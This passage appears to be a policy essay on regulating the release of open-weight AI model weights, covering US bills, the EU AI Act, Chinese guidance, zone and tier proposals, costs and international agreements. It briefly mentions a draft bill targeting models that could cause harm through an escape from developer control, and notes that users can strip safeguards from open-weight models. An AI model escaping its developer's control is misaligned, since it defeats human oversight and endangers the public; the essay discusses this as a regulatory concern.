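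According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the July version of FRONTIER would have overridden parts of state laws in California, New York and Illinois. None of the three current proposals overrides stronger state laws. The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt a model almost at once, but most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Open-weight models have recently taken four to seven months to match the hacking skills of closed ones, so abilities that only closed models have today would probably be available for download long before the Act's routine tests began.

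### European duties and Chinese guidance

The European Union's AI Act already requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, test them against attacks, report serious incidents and protect them against theft. A model counts as posing systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, unless the developer can show otherwise. The Act spares developers of open-source models some paperwork, but not if the model poses systemic risk. Protection against theft matters a great deal during a closed window, but makes little sense once anyone can download the weights.

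A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to comply. As Özcan and colleagues point out, the Code recognises that developers can hardly monitor open-weight models after release, so it encourages them to focus on earlier safeguards, clear documentation and warnings to the companies that build on the model.

The Act doesn't require approval before release. A developer does its own tests, decides whether the risk is acceptable and can then publish. The European Commission can disagree and intervene, but after publication it has only its limited recall power. The Act therefore produces evidence before release but doesn't ensure that anyone except the developer acts on it. A short waiting period between the safety report and the release of the weights would fix much of this.

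China's rules focus less on the moment of release. Its 2023 measures on generative AI apply to open and closed models, but Özcan and colleagues found that they dealt mainly with content, intellectual property and users' rights. A national standards committee, TC260, published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026. According to Tse and colleagues, the committee asks developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, tell users about risks and their own security responsibilities, and specify prohibited uses. A developer could follow all of this guidance and still publish a dangerous model. Use restrictions also disappear quickly from derivatives, so a list of prohibited uses will reach only some of the people who later run the model.

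### Zones, tiers and tests for everyone

The November framework by Tse and colleagues goes further than the official Chinese guidance. It sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. A model is green if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable both for the model itself and for versions others might make of it, including maliciously fine-tuned ones. The developer can then publish the weights with normal documentation. A yellow model is tolerable only with extra protection, so the developer releases it in stages or restricts who can use it. The developer suspends the release of a red model until a new evaluation.

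Open-weight models differ most from closed ones in the yellow zone. A company can protect a closed model in this zone with identity checks and filters, but in practice an open-weight model has to remain a hosted service, or a download for approved people only, until new evidence or better defences move it into the green zone.

This ties each decision to evidence, but under the framework developers classify their own models, using an overall judgement of where each model will run, who might misuse it, what it can do and how well society could cope. Two honest developers could easily put the same model in different zones, and one with a release date to meet will be tempted to choose the green zone. A government could adopt the zones and have someone other than the developer classify the models.

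Özcan and colleagues propose tiers in which developers give people more access as the evidence of safety improves. Most models would stay fully open. If a model is risky but scientifically valuable, only vetted researchers could download the weights, much as the UK Biobank gives approved scientists access to medical data. Others could experiment with the model in a sandbox, a closed computing environment that doesn't give them the weights. Some future models might not be safe for any of these tiers. The comparison with medical data somewhat understates the risk of leaks, given how quickly LLaMA leaked.

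One proposal is for government AI safety institutes to develop the thresholds and tests for releasing model weights, because companies reach such different decisions by themselves. In 2025 Anthropic treated its closed model Opus 4 as one that might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek published the weights of R1 with few restrictions, and an updated version outscored Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure help with weapons, so R1 may have been less dangerous, but outsiders had no common test for comparing the two models' risks.

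Anthropic would require tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, as Amodei proposed in July. Identical tests would be too lenient on open-weight models, because users can remove their safeguards. A better rule would set the same limit on expected harm for both, but test each model in the form attackers could use. Open-weight models would then fail more often because people could prevent less of the harm after release. Their developers would resent this, but an open-weight model with no serious dangers would pass as easily as a closed one.

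### What early rules would cost

Tse and colleagues begin with the benefits of openness, citing the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for the view that these may outweigh the added risk. Nobody has measured the economic benefit well. Özcan and colleagues cite an estimate that open-source software will add about 2.2% to national economies in the long run, but only as a parallel. Model weights differ enough from ordinary software that the figure for them could be much higher or lower.

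The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers in December to preserve access to open-weight models, partly because they lower the cost of AI across many industries (Dille (2026), in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). A rule that discouraged developers from opening their models would reduce competition, and it could burden small developers most. Required tests that cost $2 million would add 0.4% to the cost of a $500 million model but 40% to the cost of a $5 million one. A capability threshold would help small developers whose models are weak. A small developer with a strong model might still sell itself to a larger company unless a public laboratory tested its model for free.

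Rules that delay or block release would also hinder independent research that needs access to the weights. A 30-day hold would do this research little harm. A licensing system that kept the strongest models permanently closed would do much more, and the public would know less about the models it most needs to understand. Vetted access would allow some of this research to continue, but the developer would decide who could examine its product and criticise it.

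For many countries the main issue is autonomy. A government that can't afford to train a leading model can download one, adapt it to local languages and keep running it whatever happens abroad. Anthropic's customers abroad lost Fable 5 overnight, which gives other governments a good reason to oppose any American rule that would leave the best models only on American servers. Rules that apply before release would meet part of this objection if other governments helped write them and any holds on release expired.

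Companies may also shape the rules to suit themselves. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI advocated licensing powerful models in 2023, when it was the market leader. According to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, the White House accord may let the industry's leaders set up their own body for safety standards. Most of those companies earn more from closed models than from open ones, so they could gain from a standard that open-weight rivals find hard to meet.

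Influence can also weaken rules. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. It would let the government block a launch if a model risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control (The Brussels Times, *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law*, 2026). *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that the draft was much weaker than FRONTIER and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. Anthropic said it would revise the bill after safety advocates objected (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026). Whether influence tightens or weakens the rules, the remedy is to have people with no stake in the result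 set the thresholds and run the tests.

Governments can also abuse rules that apply before release. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that secretly names one political party a "trusted partner" and gives it a new model before an election, or approves a friend's product while delaying a competitor's. It wants any power to restrict models, including open-weight ones, to come with public disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. These protections would slow a regulator slightly, but that seems acceptable for a 30-day hold. Without them, even people who worry about dangerous models would have reason to oppose the rule.

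### Developers in other countries

The most practical objection is that foreign developers would publish anyway. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) reports that Chinese laboratories have become the global default for open weights, and proposes a legal safe harbour for open-weight models. A safe harbour usually protects a company from some lawsuits if it meets set conditions. Serious tests before release could be one of the conditions, which would give American developers a reason to test even though their Chinese rivals would not have to. Congress has also been moving towards promoting open models, with a bill to encourage the use of American ones and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026).

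An American testing rule that left out Chinese models would achieve little at present, because it would not cover the strongest downloadable models. If the rule applied to any model offered in the United States, Chinese developers would have to choose between taking the test and losing American business customers. Some would probably take the test, since Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 and helped write the zone framework even though no American law required either. A developer that refused could still publish its model on a Chinese site, where American criminals could download it. So the rule would protect people from foreign models only to the extent that foreign developers valued the American market or their own governments cooperated.

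Governments have made little progress toward an agreement. At the Paris summit in February 2025, 64 signatories endorsed open-source AI for the public, but the declaration did not deal separately with the most advanced models, and the United States and Britain did not sign. Daws reports that Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations more recently named open-weight security and talks between the United States and China as priorities. Özcan and colleagues point to the body that oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose scientific board regularly reviews how new chemistry affects the treaty.

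A narrow agreement might be enough to start with. China and the United States could each promise that their developers will test modified versions of their most capable models for help with biological weapons before publishing the weights. Neither country would have to show the other its unreleased models. Once the weights are public, the other country can repeat the tests to see whether the developer reported its results honestly. That check comes too late to stop the release, but a developer caught cheating would find it harder to get its next model onto foreign sites. Checking published weights would also be much easier than inspecting secret laboratories, because any inspector can get them.
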